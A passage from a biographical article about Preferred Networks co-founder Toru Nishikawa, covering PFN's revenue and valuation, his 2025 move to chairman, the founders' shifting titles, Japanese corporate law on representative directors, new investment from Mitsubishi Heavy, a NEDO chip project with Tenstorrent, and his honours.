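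The latest available figures are from the company-data website Craft, which lists revenue of 7.7 billion yen and a net profit of 3.1 billion for fiscal 2023. If these are right, PFN had become profitable while its sales shrank by about 9%. But earnings before interest and tax were only 1.3 billion, so at least 1.8 billion of the net profit must have come from something else, such as a tax credit or the sale of an asset. Craft gives no breakdown, and PFN has not confirmed the numbers. They also predate PLaMo Prime and the cloud service, so they don't show whether either is profitable.

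The gap between these sales and PFN's valuation drew criticism. In September 2019 Nikkei put the company's value at 351.5 billion yen, the highest of any Japanese startup and about 41 times its revenue for the year to January 2021. S&T Office Tokyo pointed out in an article that few of PFN's businesses had made a profit by July 2020, and that it was unclear whether the tie-ups with large companies would ever produce results.

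Nishikawa largely agreed. He spoke of a "sense of crisis" that PFN might become a "mystery company", known only for its high valuation, and said it had begun to focus on business in the past year or two. It had hired Tomonobu Tominaga, a former head of marketing at the supermarket chain Seiyu, and was expanding into cosmetics, games and programming lessons for children. He defended pursuing so many areas at once, saying that however carefully you choose them, you never know which will succeed.

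By 2025 he had told CNBC that it took three to five years to get from joint research to a product. Unlike the work with Toyota, the work with Eneos fits this timetable well. Preferred Networks and Eneos formed their partnership in 2019, launched Matlantis in 2021 and had the first refinery unit running by early 2023.

He also changed his mind about a stock market listing. In 2020 he did not want one unless PFN needed the money for something worthwhile. In 2025 a listing was one of the company's goals, and Okanohara expected it in three to five years, when PFN would need huge sums to sell its chips abroad.

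### What he has said about Japan and about AI

PFN emphasizes in its documents that PLaMo and MN-Core are Japanese, but in his interviews from 2018 to 2025, Nishikawa talked more about selling to the rest of the world. He wanted PFN to become a global leader like Google or Apple, then to have its technology used everywhere like Microsoft Windows. In 2025 he said that "there are limits to what we can do in Japan alone". He did not argue in any of these interviews that Japan needs its own models or chips for independence.

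His forecasts about AI have been mixed. He was right in 2020 to be cautious about self-driving cars, at least for PFN's own project. In the same interview he said the AI boom would "soon run its course", a little over two years before ChatGPT set off a much bigger one. He concluded that PFN had to look for technology beyond the AI of the day, which was reasonable whether or not the boom ended.

Preferred Networks (PFN) discussed AI risk and regulation in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of Japan's 2023 presidency of the G7. PFN filed the report in April 2025, when Nishikawa was chief executive, and reported that he led the company-wide work on risk. It also reported that it followed the Japanese government's guidelines for business, trained staff every year and had had no incidents involving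 advanced AI. Nishikawa himself does not discuss AI risk or regulation in any of these interviews.

PFN's answers on testing were vaguer. It was "considering" red teaming for its language models, which means having people try to make a model misbehave before others do. Elsewhere in the same document, PFN said it conducts such tests "as necessary". By then, PLaMo Prime had been on sale for about four months. PFN offered no rewards to outsiders who reported flaws, and it did not publish test results unless a contract required it.

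## What is his position now, and how has he been honoured?

Nishikawa has been chairman of PFN since 26 November 2025, when Okanohara took over as chief executive. Preferred Networks' *Company Factsheet* (2026), updated in July, lists him among its six directors as "Co-Founder, Chairman". Some profiles are out of date. The World Economic Forum's profile still lists him as "President and Chief Executive Officer", although he dropped the title of president in 2020.

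### Sharing power with Okanohara

For years, the two founders' titles did not reliably show who ran PFN. In June 2020 the company shortened Nishikawa's title to "Chief Executive Officer" and made Okanohara chief operating officer. A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, but PFN said in its *Notice Regarding Title Name Changes* that the founders would continue making critical decisions "together as partners without distinction of rank".

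| From | Nishikawa | Okanohara |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2020 | President & CEO | Representative Director & Executive Vice President |
| June 2020 | Chief Executive Officer | Chief Operating Officer |
| 21 December 2021 | Chief Executive Officer | Chief Executive Researcher |
| 28 February 2025 | Chief Executive Officer | Chief Technology Officer and Chief Executive Researcher |
| 26 November 2025 | Chairman | Chief Executive Officer |

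PFN created the post of chief executive researcher for Okanohara to strengthen its research and start new businesses, according to its *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2021). Kiyoshi Yamamoto, until then the chief financial officer, became chief operating officer. In February 2025 Okanohara also became chief technology officer, which put him in charge of PFN's technology strategy.

On both occasions PFN said that the founders would continue to make the critical decisions, though it did not repeat the phrase about rank. In its *Notice Regarding Title Change* (2025), it said they would make them "jointly". So the changes moved Okanohara's daily work towards research, probably without reducing his power. PFN never explained what happened when the two disagreed.

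### Why did he become chairman?

In its *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025), published that November, PFN said the new structure was meant to speed up the development and practical use of AI and other technologies, and to "strengthen execution and improve governance".

As chairman, Nishikawa is responsible for PFN's relations with stakeholders, its culture and values, staff development and finding new sources of growth. In his own comment, he added medium- and long-term strategy and governance. He said he would use his contacts inside and outside the company to build a structure that "enables agile and effective decision-making". He also said that he and Okanohara had led the company together for almost two decades, "complementing each other's roles with flexibility".

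Okanohara took charge of top management, technology and what PFN delivers to customers. His first priority was to produce measurable results in industry and society.

PFN also appointed Naoto Ono as chief operating officer. He had joined in April 2025 to run corporate planning, after working at NTT Docomo, Amazon Japan, the online marketplace Mercari and a division of Boston Consulting Group. (The notice gives his previous position as chief technology officer. This must be a mistake, since Okanohara held that post and Ono's biography on the same page puts him in corporate planning.)

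These reasons would fit almost any reorganisation, and they don't explain why the founders could no longer share the job. This time, PFN left out its usual promise of joint decisions and said that Okanohara would lead management so that the company could make "appropriate and timely decisions" in a fast-moving field. Nishikawa may still have a large say, but PFN no longer describes the founders as equals.

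PFN may have made the change to prepare for a stock market listing, though it did not mention one in its announcement. Investors in a listed company want to know who is responsible for what, and Ono had played a major part in Mercari's listing. In September 2025 PFN had also made Hiroshi Maruyama, a former director of IBM's Tokyo research laboratory, chair of its audit and supervisory committee, according to its *Leadership* page.

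The change may also have happened because Okanohara suited the job better. He already led the work on language models and ran the Matlantis business, while Nishikawa had admitted in 2020 that he did not much enjoy designing business plans. There is no good evidence that investors forced Nishikawa out. The founders together owned more than half of PFN in 2018, although they may have owned less by 2025.

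### Is he still a representative director?

Under Japan's Companies Act, the legal power to act for a company belongs to its representative directors, whom the board chooses from among its members. They can sign contracts and go to court in the company's name. A company can have several, and each can normally act alone. A company can call a director "chairman" or "chief executive" without giving that person this power.

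Suppose a chairman signs a contract to buy 1 billion yen worth of servers. The company has to pay if he is a representative director, but an ordinary director needs authorisation from someone with the power to give it. The law still protects outsiders who are misled by a title. If a company lets a director call himself president, it usually can't escape a contract by revealing later that he had no power to sign.

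Both founders were representative directors on 21 October 2025, five weeks before Nishikawa became chairman, according to Preferred Networks' company overview in Japanese. Okanohara was still a representative director in September 2026, but it is unclear whether Nishikawa was.

The July 2026 factsheet doesn't help, because it doesn't call either founder a representative director. PFN has left the term out before without any change in legal status. It disappeared from Okanohara's English title in June 2020, but an older version of PFN's *Company* page, from his time as chief executive researcher, names both founders as representative directors.

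Four of PFN's six directors sit on its audit and supervisory committee, and the Companies Act does not allow members of that committee to be representative directors. The other two directors are Nishikawa and Okanohara, so either both are representative directors or only Okanohara is. Japanese founders who become chairman often remain representative directors. PFN's entry in the public company register would show whether Nishikawa has.

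### The company he chairs

Since the change, PFN has grown from about 350 employees in October 2025 to about 450 in July 2026. Its shareholders now include the Development Bank of Japan, the financial group SBI, the publisher Kodansha and the animation studio Toei Animation, as well as the industrial companies that invested in its early years.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes power plants, aircraft and defence equipment, is due to make the largest new investment. The two companies announced in June 2026 that they would develop AI together, and on 31 August they signed an agreement for Mitsubishi Heavy to buy 10 billion yen of new PFN shares. PFN gave the terms on 16 September in *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026) ("Mitsubishi Heavy and PFN sign a capital and business alliance agreement"). The investment depended on approval by PFN's shareholders and other procedures.

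The sum is close to the 10.5 billion yen that Toyota invested in August 2017. PFN did not say how large a stake it would buy. If PFN were worth 351.5 billion yen before the deal, as Nikkei estimated in 2019, Mitsubishi Heavy would get about 2.8% of the company:

10 / (351.5 + 10) ≈ 0.028

The partners want to make machines more autonomous in infrastructure and national security, where a failure could be dangerous. They argue that Japan should build up the technology, data and operating experience at home so that it can keep using AI whatever happens abroad. Nishikawa had not made this argument in his earlier interviews, though PFN had already entered defence work through his research project for the Ministry of Defence.

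In October 2026 PFN also won government support for a new processor with Tenstorrent, an American chip company run by the chip designer Jim Keller. NEDO, the agency that had supported PLaMo 2, selected their joint proposal for a five-year project. The partners divided the work as follows, according to *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* (2026):

- PFN will develop the AI chiplets, with memory stacked on top for faster access to data. Chiplets are small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package.
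- Tenstorrent will develop the chiplets for general-purpose computing. They will support confidential computing, which protects data even while a program is using them.
- Both will work on combining the parts into a system that uses light as well as electrical signals to move data.

Universities and research institutes, including the University of Tokyo and Kobe University, will develop applications for science and for controlling machines.

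PFN's share of the project continues the approach of Nishikawa's defence research. The companies plan to turn the results into products after the five years of research, so PFN can't expect sales from this processor before about 2031. MN-Core L1000 should arrive sooner. Okanohara said in April 2026 that it would launch in 2027.

PFN was considering a stock market listing because making chips in large numbers costs a lot of money before any customer pays for them, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO as Japan's AI chip ambitions outgrow private funding*, an article for the technology news site DIGITIMES. Hsiao wrote that manufacturing an AI chip at volume, rather than designing it, had become the expensive part. Okanohara's 2025 forecast would put a listing between 2028 and 2030.

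Okanohara, rather than Nishikawa, spoke for PFN on the Mitsubishi Heavy deal, appearing as representative director and president beside Eisaku Ito, Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive. The Tenstorrent announcement quotes no executive. Okanohara also represented PFN at a finance ministry seminar on 24 April 2026, with slides titled *生成AIの進化と未来* (2026) ("The evolution and future of generative AI").

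This fits the division of labour that PFN announced in 2025, since a chief executive normally speaks about a large deal. It doesn't show how active Nishikawa is, because a chairman who looks after shareholders and company culture can do most of that work in private.

### Honours and public appointments

PFN's biographies list one personal award for Nishikawa, the Software Japan Award from the Information Processing Society of Japan, a learned society for computing, but they give different years. His current biography in Nishikawa and Okanohara's *Co-Founders' Message* gives 2012, while Preferred Networks' *Biographies* from July 2025 and its Japanese version from the same month give 2013.

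The later biography may be a correction, or both dates could be right. Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March, so the society could have presented an award for fiscal 2012 in early 2013. The exact year remains uncertain without the society's own record.

None of the biographies gives a reason for the award. In either year Nishikawa was running PFI, and PFN did not exist yet, so the society was most likely recognising his work at PFI. Its best-known products at the time were Sedue and Jubatus.

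The Japanese biography also lists the MITOU funding for HDML and the 19th place in San Antonio. Both are part of his personal record, though the funding was for a project and he shared the contest result with his team. MN-3's three first places in the Green500 belong to PFN, but his biographies mention them as achievements under his leadership.

His best-documented public role was with the New Industrial Structure Committee, an economy ministry (METI) panel on how new technology would change Japanese industry. METI listed him as a guest rather than a member. The members included Hiroaki Nakanishi, the chairman of Hitachi, and Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. According to a later METI list, Nishikawa attended the fourth, ninth, 13th, 15th and 16th meetings and a follow-up session.

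In August 2017 he spoke at a symposium on the *New Industrial Structure Vision*, the strategy that came out of this work. His slides, *IoTのエンジンとなるディープラーニング* (2017) ("Deep learning as the engine of the internet of things"), gave examples of PFN's work with the technology. PFN had come second in Amazon's contest for robots that pick goods from warehouse shelves, with the same score as the winner. Its program for colouring line drawings had processed 200,000 to 300,000 pictures a day when it came out, and was still processing 20,000 to 30,000 a day.

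The communications ministry's website also has slides from a later talk by Nishikawa, *AIの新しい応用と、それを支える計算基盤の進化* ("New applications of AI and the evolution of the computing that supports them"). These talks were not appointments, but Okanohara has a formal role in AI policy as a member of the panel on Japan's AI guidelines for business.
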